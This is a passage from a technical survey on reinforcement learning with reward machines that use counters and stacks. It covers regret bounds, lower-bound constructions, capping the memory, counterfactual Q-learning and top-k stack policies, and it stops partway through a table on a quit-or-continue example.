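Bourel and colleagues designed UCRL-PRM to avoid this. Their reward machines may be probabilistic, so a label σ moves the machine from state u to u′ with probability τ(u′|u,σ). For example, an access card may work only on some swipes. The agent observes the environment state and the machine state but doesn't know the transition probabilities of either. UCRL-PRM keeps a count for each environment state-action pair and a separate count for each machine state-label pair, so a visit to a grid cell improves the estimate for that cell whatever the machine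 state.

The uncertainty about a product transition is at most the sum of the uncertainties about the environment transition and the machine transition. Finding the best combination of an environment and a machine within their separate confidence sets requires solving a bilinear programme, which is NP-hard in general. UCRL-PRM instead searches over all product processes whose transition probabilities lie within the summed widths. This larger set contains the true product process whenever the separate sets contain the true environment and machine, so the learner remains optimistic, and the search requires only linear programmes.

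Let O be the number of environment states, M the number of machine states, and L the number of pairs of a machine state and a label that matters there. D× is the diameter of the product. With probability at least 1−3δ, and for all T from 2 upwards, the regret of UCRL-PRM is at most of order

D×√(OAT(O + log(T/δ))) + D×√(LT(M + log(T/δ))),

plus a term that grows like log T. The environment and the machine now contribute separate terms, where UCRL2 has the product of their sizes. Suppose the learner had to discover the transitions of the 201-state counting machine, with three relevant letters in each state. For very long runs, the factor in front of D×√(T log T) is √432 + √603, or about 45. UCRL2 with equally good confidence sets has √86,832, or about 295. A second version of UCRL-PRM uses tighter sets based on Bernstein's inequality. Its main terms count only the next states that can really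 occur, which helps on a grid, where a move leads to a few neighbouring cells.

For a counter, treating each configuration as a machine state makes M and L infinite. But a counter's rules are deterministic and the designer wrote them, so there is nothing about the machine to learn. Bourel and colleagues prove a separate bound for deterministic machines, in which the number of machine states does not appear at all:

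√(c·AT(O + log(T/δ))) + D×√(T log(T/δ)).

The constant c depends on a new kind of diameter.

### The restricted diameter

When the agent acts in a product state (u,o), the labels available at o can take the machine only to certain next states. The restricted diameter D(u,o) is the largest expected travel time between any two product states whose machine parts are among those next states, again using the fastest policy. An error in the model at (u,o) affects only where the agent lands next, so the resulting loss depends on how much the possible landing states differ in value. The restricted diameter limits that difference and is never larger than D×. The constant c is the sum, over all environment states o, of the square of the largest D(u,o) over all machine states u.

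Bourel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a machine whose M states form a cycle. The environment has two states, o₀ and o₁. The machine does not move in o₀. In o₁, one action moves it a step clockwise and the other a step anticlockwise. A number δ between 0 and ½ (unrelated to the δ in the bounds) sets the transition probabilities, and the agent waits about 1/δ steps for each chance to move the machine. The restricted diameters are about 1/δ at o₀ and 2/δ at o₁, because the two machine states reachable from o₁ are two moves apart. Reaching the far side of the cycle takes about M/2 moves, so D× is about M/(2δ). With δ = 0.1 and 100 machine states, the restricted diameters are about 10 and 21, and D× is about 501.

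### A counter in the deterministic bound

If a counter replaces the cycle, with one action in o₁ raising it by 1 and the other lowering it by 1, the machine can move directly only between adjacent counts. Each such move takes about 2/δ steps, however large the count is. With δ = 0.1, the constant c is about 10² + 21² = 541, even though the machine has infinitely many configurations. The first term of the bound is therefore finite and still grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

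The other term becomes infinite. Getting from count 0 to count n takes about n/δ steps, and n can be as large as one likes, so no largest travel time exists and D× is infinite. The expression D×√(T log(T/δ)) is then infinite for every T, and the bound gives no information. (The theorem assumes a finite machine, so it would not apply in any case, but the formula shows which part of it breaks.)

Part of this infinity comes from how the proof handles randomness in the next state. On each step, the proof allows the value of the state the agent reaches to differ by up to D× from the average over all possible next states. These next states all belong to the same restricted set, so the largest restricted diameter would also work as the bound, and using it would make this term finite for the counter.

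The proof uses D× once more, and here a counter does cause trouble. For each phase of constant policy, the proof adds the difference in value between the states where the phase begins and ends. With a deterministic machine there are only a few phases, at most OA·log₂(8T/(OA)), but a counter can change a lot during one of them. If it climbs to T/2, the difference can be of order T and the bound is useless. If it stays below 30, the difference is at most about 30/δ. The regret therefore depends on how far the counter actually goes in T steps rather than on its possible range.

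UCRL-PRM's planning step also needs finitely many states. To choose its optimistic policy, the algorithm recomputes a value for every product state in each round and stops once all the values are rising at nearly the same rate. An unbounded counter creates infinitely many product states, so the first round would never end, as with synchronous Q-learning. Even if each round could finish, the stopping rule would not help, because if the only reward is at count zero, every count above n still has a value of zero after n rounds.

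### A lower bound that grows with the diameter

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm would remove the diameter altogether. Bourel and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. For suitable O, A, M and D×, and for T ≥ D×·OA, they construct a family of tasks with deterministic reward machines in which any learner has an expected regret of at least

c₀√(D×·OA·T)

on some task, where c₀ is a fixed positive number.

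Their environment is a tree whose leaves offer about OA choices. Every choice leads to one of two waiting rooms with equal probability, except for one choice that slightly favours the first room. The machine has two cycles of similar length. Leaving the first room starts a cycle that pays a reward for each step spent waiting, while leaving the second starts a cycle that pays nothing. Until the machine is back at its starting state, no action changes which cycle it is on. A single choice thus decides the rewards for about D× steps, and the agent gets only about T/D× choices that matter. To find the best of k options in n attempts, any learner must lose about √(kn) times what one attempt is worth. With k = OA, n = T/D× and a stake of about D×, the loss is

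D× · √(OA·T/D×) = √(D×·OA·T).

Now let the diameter grow with the length of the run by setting D× = T/(OA). The condition T ≥ D×·OA still holds, and the lower bound becomes

c₀√( (T/(OA)) · OA · T ) = c₀T.

The regret is now linear, so the average loss per step never falls below c₀. The theorem also requires D× to be at least M(6 + 2·log_A O). With 8 environment states, 2 actions and 3 machine states, the diameter D× must be at least 36, so the argument works for every T ≥ 576.

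Therefore, no learner can have a regret bound that grows more slowly than T and holds for every task if the tasks may have arbitrarily large diameters. A particular counter task may still be learnable, because the argument uses a different task for each T. Each of these tasks has a finite diameter, so UCRL-PRM's regret on any one of them eventually grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The construction needs only three machine states because the long waits come from the environment.

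An infinite diameter can even be harmless. For example, an environment might have one state and two actions, one that raises the counter by 1 and one that lowers it by 1 unless it is already zero. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends at count zero. The diameter is infinite because reaching count n from zero takes n steps and n is unbounded. But a learner that starts at zero, knows how the machine works, tries each action once and then always chooses the lowering action loses a total reward of only 1 over the entire run.

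### Episodes of fixed length

If the environment restarts after every H steps, the learner never has to return from a distant configuration, so the analysis no longer involves the diameter. Lin and Zhang (2024) study this setting in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, for a learner that knows the machine but not the environment. Regret here is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the expected reward of the learner's policy in each episode, summed over all episodes.

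Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, also counts visits to environment pairs only. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, so that little-tried actions look attractive. To set the bonus, it asks how much the expected future reward varies with the next environment state, given the current machine state. With probability at least 1−ρ, its regret is at most

72ι√(OAHT) + 2500·H²O²A^(3/2)·ι² + 4H√(Tι), where ι = ln(6MOAT/ρ).

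The number of machine states M appears in the regret bound only inside the logarithm. An algorithm that treats the product as an ordinary process has worst-case regret of at least order √(HMOAT).

A counter that starts at zero and rises by at most 1 per step stays at or below H in an episode of H steps. With two control states and H = 1,000, it has 2,002 possible configurations, which add 7.6 to ι. A stack with a two-symbol alphabet has about 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible contents, which add about 694. That makes the bound much larger, but it still grows only like √T up to logarithms. The regret guarantee still holds with unbounded memory here because the episode length limits how much memory can be used. However, UCBVI-PRM goes through every machine state when it plans, which is feasible for 2,002 configurations and impossible for 2¹⁰⁰¹.

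The constants are also large. Lin and Zhang's improvement over earlier bounds takes full effect once T exceeds H³O³A². For a grid of 108 cells, four actions and episodes of 100 steps, this threshold is about 20 trillion steps.

Lin and Zhang have a second result that covers every reward that depends on history, including those from counters and stacks. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards, and then receives the reward function and plans with the environment it has estimated. Errors in that estimate affect the expected reward of any policy in a simple way. Each wrong transition probability contributes at most the size of the error, times how often the policy uses that transition, times the largest expected reward G that any trajectory can earn. The proof never needs a machine state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, about

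O⁵A³H²G²/ε²

episodes are enough to come within ε of the best policy for any such reward, plus whatever error the planner makes. For the same grid with G = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is around 10¹⁸ episodes, so the result matters mainly for what is absent from the formula. How complicated the reward is has no effect on the amount of experience required, and the whole difficulty moves to the planner.

Bourel and colleagues note that general history-dependent processes are not PAC-learnable, meaning that no bounded number of samples suffices to learn them to a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. Both transitions and rewards in these processes may depend on the whole history. Lin and Zhang keep the transitions Markovian and fix H in advance. Without a fixed H, the memory has to be kept small in some other way.

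### When the memory tends to empty

The counter itself may do this if it falls more often than it rises. The random walk from the convergence argument falls with probability 0.6 and rises with probability 0.4. In the long run, it spends a fraction (2/3)ⁿ of its time at level n or above, which is about one in a million for n = 34. Its visits to high levels are clustered, so the highest level in a run of a million steps is usually lower, at about 28, and roughly one run in fifteen reaches 34. A run a hundred times as long gets only about 11 levels higher.

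The sum of 1/√N_t then behaves as if the machine were finite. For a fixed policy in an environment with one state, the counting step gives at most 2√(levels × T):

| Counter's behaviour | Levels visited in a million steps | Limit on the sum | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 0.6, rises 0.4 | about 29 | 11,000 | 0.01 |
| Equal odds | about 1,250 | 71,000 | 0.07 |
| Falls 0.4, rises 0.6 | about 200,000 | 894,000 | 0.89 |

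For the falling counter, even this overstates the regret, because the visits are mostly at low levels. The expected number of visits to level n is about T·(1/3)(2/3)ⁿ. Summing twice the square root of this over infinitely many levels gives about 6.3√T, or 6,300 for a million steps, so the result no longer depends on the number of levels. For a stack with two equally likely symbols and the same odds, the sum grows faster, roughly like T^0.63, because each height has many possible contents.

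Anselmi and colleagues turn this idea into a regret bound. In their model, jobs wait in a queue with room for S−1 of them, and the learner chooses how fast a processor runs. Running faster uses more energy, and a job that misses its deadline leaves the queue and incurs a penalty. A slightly modified UCRL2 has a regret of order √(E₂AT), up to logarithms, where E₂ depends on how the queue length is distributed when the processor never runs and has a limit that does not depend on S. A bound containing √D would be too large to be useful, because long queues are so rare that the diameter D is at least of order S^(S−2), which is a hundred million for S = 10. States that the agent hardly ever visits contribute little to the average reward, so the learner does not need to know much about them.

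The proof relies on two properties of the queue. First, more jobs leave unserved as the queue gets longer, so it tends to shrink even under the worst policy. Second, the difference in value between queue lengths s−1 and s grows no faster than log s, much as the restricted diameter stays small for a counter. The rewards are bounded, as they are for a reward machine that gives a fixed reward per transition. But the theorem covers finite queues, and in many counter tasks a bad policy can keep increasing the count indefinitely.

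### Regret with infinitely many states

*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Adler and Subramanian, 2023) proves a regret bound for infinite state spaces. Each state is a list of d non-negative integers, which could be the values of d counters. The transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter, and the learner starts with a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values. At the start of each phase, the learner draws a value from its current distribution and follows the policy that would be optimal if that value were correct, a method called Thompson sampling.

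A phase is due to end once it has lasted longer than the previous one or the visits to some state-action pair have doubled. The learner then keeps the old policy until every counter is back at zero before drawing a new value. Adler and Subramanian add this wait so that every phase starts from the same state, because their proof cannot allow for every possible starting state when there are infinitely many. The wait would be unnecessary in a finite process.

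Adler and Subramanian's main assumption is a drift condition. It requires a function V of the state, called a Lyapunov function, with values of at least 1. Outside some finite set of states, the expected value of V after one step must be at most γV, for a fixed γ below 1. For the counter that falls with probability 0.6, V(n) = 1.22ⁿ works because the expected factor per step is 0.4 × 1.22 + 0.6/1.22, or about 0.98. For a counter that tends to rise, no function of the form bⁿ with b > 1 works. They also assume that the sum of the counters rises by at most a fixed amount h per step, which is true of any counting reward automaton with a bounded number of silent moves between two actions.

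Under these and some further conditions, the expected highest level reached in T steps grows no faster than log T, and the regret, averaged over the learner's initial uncertainty, is of order

d·h^d·√(AT),

leaving out logarithms and several constants that describe the drift and the costs. The logarithmic limit on the highest level is essential. In T steps a counter could in principle reach hT, and Adler and Subramanian calculate that putting this worst case into a finite-state bound would give a regret of order T^(d+0.5). For one counter that is T^1.5, which is no guarantee at all.

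The drift condition is strong because it requires the best policy for each parameter value to keep the counters stable under every other value too. Suppose the learner does not know which of two actions lowers the counter. The policy that is best if the first action lowers it always uses that action, so the counter rises forever if only the second action lowers it. The theorem therefore excludes the uncertainty that made Q-learning fail with a rising counter.

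Reward machines also conflict with Adler and Subramanian's assumption about costs. For any given number, the cost per step must exceed it in all but finitely many states, as in a queue where each waiting customer adds to the cost. An ordinary counter task violates this assumption because its rewards are bounded. Penalizing high counts could satisfy it but would change the task. The assumption matters because, with bounded costs and infinitely many states, a best fixed policy may not exist, or may drive the state to infinity. The learner also needs the optimal policy for every parameter value it might draw, but exact solutions are known for only a few queueing models. Adler and Subramanian show that nearly optimal policies are enough if they satisfy the same drift conditions.

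They tested the method on two systems with two servers of unknown speed, averaging over 2,000 simulated runs. Regret grew more slowly than time in both systems, and was larger when customers arrived faster. This agrees with the theory, because faster arrivals weaken the downward drift.

More recent work on queues obtains similar rates by assuming that less is unknown or by changing the benchmark. *Drift Plus Optimistic Penalty* (2025) assumes that only the transmission costs in a network are unknown. It combines a Lyapunov argument with optimistic cost estimates and proves a regret of order √T·log T, measured against T times the optimal value of a fixed optimisation problem, which no policy can beat. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) considers a queueing problem like that of Anselmi and colleagues and improves on their dependence on the number of actions,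 A, by a factor of √A, but its bound has an extra factor of L³. Since L grows with the size of the state space, the bound suits small queues with many actions. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) analyses total queue length directly and compares it with an empty queue instead of an ideal policy.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2020), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning with Unbounded State Space*, proposed the more modest goal of stability, meaning that the state remains in a bounded region. They argue that a policy computed from a finite set of samples cannot perform well throughout an unbounded state space, so the agent has to keep learning while it acts. Their method chooses actions using simulated futures. For a counter task, stability would prevent the count from growing without limit, but it would not ensure that the agent earns much reward. It can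 even conflict with the task. If a machine gives a reward of 1 for every step with a count above zero, a policy that raises the counter forever is optimal.

### Goals that defeat even a finite product

A finite product does not guarantee learnability either. Temporal logic can express goals about an entire infinite run, such as "never enter the lava" or "return to the charger again and again", and a finite automaton can track each of these. Average-reward learning usually requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, but Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, 2026) point out that the product may lose this property. A robot may be able to walk out of the lava, but the automaton for "never enter the lava" stays in its failure state. For goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can spoil, such as returning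 to the charger, Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that preserve the property and prove that their learning method converges.

Convergence still does not bound the number of samples needed. Suppose an agent beside the lava can choose between a safe action and one that leads into the lava with probability p > 0 each time. Always choosing the safe action achieves "never enter the lava" with probability 1, while always choosing the other achieves it with probability 0, however small p is. If p is one in a billion, a learner limited to a million steps has at most a 0.1% chance of seeing any difference between the actions. No number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p, so the goal is not PAC-learnable even though the product has only two states. A discount factor or a fixed episode length removes this difficulty, because an accident that almost never happens within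 the relevant time then has almost no effect on the expected return.

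## Capping the counter or the stack

A fixed episode length and a discount factor both limit how much of the future matters, and so how much memory a reward machine can usefully fill. The most common repair for an infinite product builds on this by capping the counter or the stack, which makes the product finite and restores the classical convergence theorem. With one counter, the resulting table is small enough to use, but with a two-symbol stack it is usually too large for any computer.

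### The capped product

Bester and colleagues define counting reward automata with no limit on the counters, for any task that a formal language can describe. Their convergence theorem covers less. It assumes that no episode lasts longer than H steps, so that a counter starting at zero can never exceed

c_max = H × (the largest amount that one transition adds).

With k counters, each capped at c_max, the product has |S|·|U|·(c_max+1)ᵏ working states. On the 108-cell grid, with two control states and 100-step episodes, one counter that rises by at most 1 per step gives 21,816 states, and two give about 2.2 million.

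Tristan Bester (2024) makes the effect of the cap explicit in a master's thesis that expands on the original paper and is also called *Counting Reward Automata*. If each combination of control state and counter values is treated as a separate state, the capped automaton becomes an ordinary reward machine with (c_max+1)ᵏ times as many states, and the counters are just a shorter way to write it. Convergence on the capped product therefore follows from the existing theorem for finite reward machines.

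The formula for c_max includes steps but leaves out silent moves, so the cap can be too low. If an automaton can make up to e silent moves after reading a label, the safe limit is e+1 times higher. Some automata have no fixed e, including the two-counter machines that simulate a Turing machine. These machines use silent moves to double a counter, and H doublings turn a count of 1 into 2ᴴ. The cap as defined is therefore too low for the machines that give counting automata their full expressive power.

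The time limit also makes a state's value depend on how many steps are left. Suppose the agent is four steps away from completing a task with reward 1. Its state has value γ³ with 50 steps left, but value 0 with three steps left. The capped product doesn't record the step number, so both cases share one table entry. A designer can add the step number to the environment state, which makes the table up to H times larger. Alternatively, the learner can treat the cut-off as an interruption and keep using its value estimate for the state where the episode stopped. It then learns the values of a process without a time limit, and the cap on the counter becomes an approximation.

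### Counterfactual Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning works on the capped product but updates only one Q-table entry per step. Methods for finite reward machines already update the entries for all machine states at once, and Bester and colleagues extend this idea to counters. Their algorithm, counterfactual Q-learning, works as follows.

1. Set every entry Q(s,u,c,a) to zero. At the start of each episode, put the automaton in its initial control state with all counters at zero.
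2. In the current state (s,u,c), choose an action a, usually the one with the highest entry and occasionally a random one.
3. Take the action, observe the next environment state s′ and compute the label L(s,a,s′).
4. For every control state uᵢ and every combination of counter values cⱼ up to the cap, work out the configuration (u′,c′) and the reward r that this label would have produced.
5. If u′ or s′ is terminal, move the entry Q(s,uᵢ,cⱼ,a) towards r. Otherwise, move it towards r + γ max Q(s′,u′,c′,a′).
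6. Move the real automaton to its real next configuration and return to step 2, unless the episode is over.

The published pseudocode starts the loop over counter values at 1. Read literally, it would never update the entries for a count of zero, where every episode begins, so the loop has to start at 0.

In the A-B-C task with γ = 0.9 and α = ½, suppose the agent steps onto the C cell in its first episode before seeing any A. The episode ends without a reward, but the same step would have completed the task from control state u₁ with one C left to see, so the entry for that configuration rises from 0 to 0.5. In a later episode, the agent reaches u₁ with five C's left and steps onto the C cell twice, both times from the same neighbouring cell as before. The entry for one C left is now 0.875, and the entry for two left is about 0.15, although the agent has never had fewer than three left.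 Value still spreads up the table one counter value at a time, but the agent no longer needs to reach those counter values itself.

These extra updates are legitimate because the probability p(s′|s,a) is the same for every machine state, so an observed move from s to s′ is a valid sample for all of them. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives this argument for finite automata, including ones that the agent has inferred, and Bester and colleagues apply Watkins and Dayan's proof on the same grounds. All the entries updated in one step share a single random outcome, so their errors are correlated. The proof still holds because it only requires the noise in each entry to average zero given the past.

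The visiting condition also becomes easier to meet, because the agent only has to try every action in every environment state infinitely often, whatever the count is. In the earlier example, a learner whose counter drifted upwards had a one in three chance of never finding the reward for lowering the count from 1 to 0. With counterfactual updates, it would find this reward the first time it lowered the counter, even from 50 to 49.

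All of this depends on step 4 finishing. With two control states and one counter capped at 100, each action triggers 202 updates. Without a cap, the loop runs through all the natural numbers, so the agent never takes a second action.

To save time, Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over counter values that the agent has already seen. The loop would then be finite even without a cap, because the agent has seen only finitely many values at any moment. Their theorem does not cover an uncapped version, but the entry-by-entry argument does, provided that every value eventually turns up and the agent keeps trying every action in every environment state. The work per step would keep growing as the agent reached new values.

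A cap requires a rule for what happens when a counterfactual update would raise the counter above it. The simplest choice is to leave the counter at c_max. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the counter rises by at most 1 per step, an agent at count c cannot notice the difference for at least c_max − c steps. The cap therefore changes the optimal value there by at most

γ^(c_max − c) / (1−γ).

For γ = 0.9, the bound 100 levels below the cap is about 0.0003. Close to the cap, the bound is too weak to be useful.

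Some kinds of memory, such as clocks, can be capped without error. *About Time* (2025) studies timed reward machines, which have clocks and can require, for example, that a taxi drop off its passenger before a deadline. A standard timed automaton only compares its clocks with fixed numbers, so all readings above the largest of these numbers are equivalent. A counter has no such threshold, because a count of 51 always requires one more C than a count of 50.

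### What the experiments tested

In their original paper, Bester and colleagues used a letter world in which the agent had to see N A's, then B, then C, then N D's. They used one counting automaton for all N, while the comparison methods used a separate finite reward machine for each N and had to learn a new policy each time. Over 40 trials, the agent with the counting automaton needed fewer interactions to solve the task. It also learned faster over five trials of the office task with mail and coffee. In a third test, the agent had to deliver exactly one item of mail, using an automaton built from a description written by ChatGPT. That task needs no counter, and the counting and finite versions performed about equally over ten trials.

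The thesis proves that counterfactual updates on a capped counting automaton use the same information as counterfactual updates on the equivalent finite machine, so the two should learn equally fast. Bester tested this on the A-B-C task with N drawn uniformly from 1 to 3, γ = 0.99, 100,000 interactions and 100 runs per method. The two counterfactual methods had nearly identical success rates, and both learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning. The ranking was the same on the office task, which had two counters and one to three items of mail, and the gap was wider. The advantage over finite machines in the first two results therefore came from using one machine for all N instead of a separate machine for each.

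Results for counts up to 3 are weak evidence about unbounded memory, because a finite machine with 7 working states can handle the A-B-C task in this range. The thesis also tests task lengths from 1 to 7, using neural networks in place of tables. The number of samples needed rose with length for both methods, but far more steeply without counterfactual updates, because a random agent completes longer tasks less often and, without those updates, a completed task is the only source of reward.

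Two additions to the tabular method had mixed results. Extra rewards for progress through the automaton sped up counterfactual Q-learning in both environments. Training a separate small policy for each change of configuration worked best in the office environment, but in the letter world this approach learned quickly and then settled on worse policies.

The hardest test had three counters and a continuous environment, where the agent had to stay close to three moving targets in turn while avoiding a pursuer. When the reward depended on the distance to the target, the counting version did as well after 100,000 interactions as the finite version did after 400,000. But the counting version also made four times as many network updates per interaction, which alone could explain much of the difference.

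Varricchione and colleagues ran an independent test on the A-B-C task in which N has no upper limit, although long runs of A's are rare. Counterfactual Q-learning with a counter learned to complete the task. Ordinary Q-learning began to improve only near the end of training, whether its table included the counter value or the full stack.

### Table sizes for stacks and counters

A cap on episode length also limits a stack. Suppose an episode lasts n steps, a transition adds at most m symbols, and the machine makes at most e silent pushing moves between two labels. Varricchione and colleagues calculate that the stack then holds at most

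ℓ = n·m·(e+1)

symbols. Their formula does count silent moves, unlike the one for c_max. With a single stack symbol, there are ℓ+1 possible contents, one for each length. With |Γ| ≥ 2 symbols, there are

1 + |Γ| + |Γ|² + … + |Γ|^ℓ = (|Γ|^(ℓ+1) − 1) / (|Γ| − 1).

The table for a policy that sees the full stack can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the machine pushes at most one symbol per step, an episode of 20 steps allows 21 contents with one symbol and 2,097,151 with two. (A policy that sees only the top few symbols needs a much smaller table.)

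These are upper limits, and a particular task may use far fewer contents. In the A-B-C task, only the number of □'s on the stack varies, so the number of contents grows linearly, as it does with a counter.

For other tasks, exponential growth is unavoidable, and replacing the stack with counters does not help. The standard example is the language of marked palindromes, in which a string of zeros and ones is followed by a marker x and then by the same string backwards, as in 011x110. If a machine reached the same configuration after 011 as after 010, and it accepted 011x110, it would also accept 010x110, which is not a palindrome. Every string of length m must therefore lead to a different configuration, and there are 2ᵐ such strings. In an episode of length n, the marker may not appear until the end, or at all, so Varricchione and colleagues conclude that any counting automaton for this task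 needs on the order of 2ⁿ combinations of counter values. They also show that for any task a pushdown machine can express, some counting automaton stays within the same exponential upper bound as the pushdown machine.

The palindrome argument goes back to Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, in *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968), who also worked out how high the counters have to go. A machine with q control states and k counters, none above t, has at most q(t+1)ᵏ configurations. To tell all strings of length m apart, it needs

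q(t+1)ᵏ ≥ 2ᵐ,

so t must grow at least in proportion to 2^(m/k). With 10 control states, two counters and strings of 40 symbols, some counter has to exceed 331,000. In Fischer and colleagues' model a counter changes by at most 1 per move, so reading 40 symbols can take hundreds of thousands of moves, nearly all of them silent.

The definition of c_max fails here. For 40 steps and an increment of 1, it caps the counters at 40, which leaves at most 10 × 41² = 16,810 configurations for more than a trillion strings. The capped machine would therefore give most strings the same configuration as some other string. A cap high enough to avoid this makes the loop in counterfactual Q-learning exponentially long, and Varricchione and colleagues found that the algorithm never succeeded in a maze task with the same structure.

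### Choosing a cap from the discount factor

A task without a time limit has no H from which to calculate a cap, but discounting can supply one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from step n onwards is worth at most γⁿ/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, n must satisfy

0.99ⁿ / 0.01 ≤ 0.01, which means n ≥ ln(10,000) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 916.4.

So 917 steps are enough. A counter that starts at zero and rises by at most 1 per step takes one of 918 values in that time. Two counters have 918² = 842,724 combinations, and a two-symbol stack that grows by at most one symbol per step has 2⁹¹⁸ − 1 possible contents, or about 2×10²⁷⁶. The same calculation for other discount factors gives:

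| γ | Steps | One counter | Two counters | Two-symbol stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 67 | 4,489 | 1.5×10²⁰ |
| 0.99 | 917 | 918 | 842,724 | 2×10²⁷⁶ |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 11,509 | about 132 million | 4×10³⁴⁶⁴ |

The table size is each figure times the numbers of environment states, control states and actions. For the 108-cell grid with two control states, four actions and γ = 0.99, one counter gives a table of about 793,000 entries and two counters give about 728 million. A two-symbol stack makes the table impractically large even for γ = 0.9.

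The error of 0.01 applies to the optimal value from an empty counter or stack. A policy that is optimal for the capped product can lose up to 0.02 in the original task, because its value in the capped product may be 0.01 too high and the best policy's value 0.01 too low. Increasing the cap from 917 to 986 would reduce the possible loss to 0.01.

Knowing more about the task can greatly reduce these numbers. In the A-B-C task, the only reward is a single 1 at the end, so rewards from step n onwards are worth at most γⁿ, and 459 steps are enough. The count must also return to zero within those steps, which rules out counts above 229. A two-symbol stack with this cap would still have about 10⁶⁹ possible contents. Knowing the probabilities of different counts helps much more. If the number of A's is 8 or higher in only one episode out of 128, a cap of 7 lowers expected return by at most 0.008.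 One counter then needs 8 values, and a two-symbol stack has 255 possible contents. But the designer has to know these probabilities in advance, and in reinforcement learning they are usually part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

Once the cap is in place, Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies in full, and the whole table converges uniformly because it is finite. The guarantee covers only the capped task, and the agent learns nothing about what to do at higher counts. Counterfactual updates keep the experience needed from growing in proportion to the table, but the computation still grows in proportion to it. At γ = 0.99 with two control states, every action triggers 1,836 updates for one counter and about 1.7 million for two. With two counters, a training run of 100,000 steps, as in the thesis, would take around 170 billion updates.

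## Policies that see only the top of the stack

Varricchione and colleagues also consider limiting what the agent sees of the stack instead of capping the stack itself. The pushdown reward machine keeps its whole stack and gives the same rewards as before, but the agent chooses its action based only on the environment state, the control state and the top k stack symbols, for some fixed k. They call this a k-policy, or a top-k policy in an earlier version of their paper. Its table is finite however high the stack grows. With two stack symbols and k = 1, the agent can see only that one symbol is on top, that the other is on top, or that the stack is empty.

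The product process is still infinite and Markovian, but the agent no longer observes its full state. A top-k policy may therefore earn less reward than a policy that uses the full state. Even when a top-k policy is optimal, Q-learning may fail to find it.

### Testing whether the top symbols are enough

Two product states are k-equivalent if they share the environment state, the control state and the top k stack symbols. Varricchione and colleagues propose computing the optimal values of the full product by value iteration and then comparing k-equivalent states. If all the states in each k-equivalent group have the same value and the same set of optimal actions, a top-k policy can do as well as the best policy with access to the entire stack by taking one of the shared optimal actions in each group.

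Nobody can run this test on an unbounded stack, because one round of value iteration would never finish and there would be infinitely many stacks to compare. Varricchione and colleagues therefore limit the stack to the greatest length an episode allows. A pass at that length may not hold for a greater one.

The test also requires all the states in a group to have equal values, although its proof only needs them to share an optimal action. The maze task, in which the agent finds a treasure and retraces its steps, has states that share an optimal action but differ in value. On the way back, the top symbol is the latest move that the agent has not yet undone, so the right action is always the reverse of that move. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that k = 1 is enough.

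The values still differ within a group. Consider a cell two steps to the right of the entrance, which the agent passes on its way back. If it originally walked straight there, it has two moves left to undo, and with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the entrance its state is worth 0.9. If it originally went right, right, left and right, it has four moves to undo and the state is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. "Right" is on top in both cases. Read literally, the test rejects the maze for every γ below 1, although the top symbol is all the agent needs. (Without discounting, which the earlier version of the paper allowed, the two values are equal.)

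In other tasks the lower symbols matter. Varricchione and colleagues describe an agent that has to clean a sequence of rooms. The stack lists the rooms, and each one needs different supplies. An agent that sees the whole list can collect everything in one visit to the storage room, while one that sees only the next room has to keep going back.

### Quit or continue

We can calculate the loss in a smaller example, where the stack holds n copies of □ above a bottom marker #. At each step the agent can quit, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the run, or continue, which removes one □ and gives a reward of −1. Removing the last □ gives another 10 and ends the run. Without discounting, emptying the stack gives a total reward of 10 − n, so continuing is better when n is below 7, quitting is better when n is above 7, and the two are equal at n = 7.

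With k = 1, the agent sees □ in all these cases. Suppose n is 2 in half the runs and 10 in the other half. An agent that sees the whole stack earns 8 in the short runs and quits for 3 in the long ones, averaging 5.5. An agent that sees only the top symbol can quit every time for 3, or continue every time for an average of 4.

The example also shows why a successful test on a capped stack can be misleading. If the cap is six symbols, continuing is optimal everywhere, and the conflict appears only when the cap is higher.

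A larger k solves this task. With k = 7, the agent sees the marker whenever n is 6 or less, and quitting is optimal for every larger n. The formal test needs k = 8, because both actions are optimal at n = 7 but only quitting is optimal at n = 8. The required k also depends on the payoffs. With a final reward of 100 instead of 10, the agent would have to see 97 symbols. The agent lacks only one number, the expected reward from emptying the rest of the stack. The exit values in recursive Q-learning are numbers of this kind.

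### Q-learning on merged states

The process is not Markovian to an agent that sees only the top symbol. After the agent continues from □, whether it sees □ again or the run ends depends on how many symbols it has already removed. Tabular Q-learning uses samples from every depth to update the same entry, so the entry tends towards an average over depths, weighted by how often the agent visits each one.

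This can ruin the result even when the top symbol is sufficient. If every run starts with n = 4, continuing is now optimal at every depth and earns 6. If the agent explores by choosing each action with probability ½, then in 16 typical runs it continues 8 times with four symbols left, 4 times with three, twice with two and once with one. Only one of these 15 moves removes the last symbol.

Let q be the fraction of "continue" moves that remove the last symbol. The learned value x of continuing then satisfies

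x = −1 + 10q + (1−q) · max(3, x),

because each such move costs 1, earns 10 with frequency q, and otherwise leads back to □, where the agent can quit for 3 or continue again. The solution is 10 − 1/q if q is above 1/7, and 2 + 7q if it is not. With q = 1/15, x is about 2.47. That is less than 3, so the agent learns to quit and earns half of what it could.

| Chance of continuing while exploring | "Continue" moves per final removal | Learned value of continuing | Learned policy |
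|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 5.28 | continue |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2.47 | quit |
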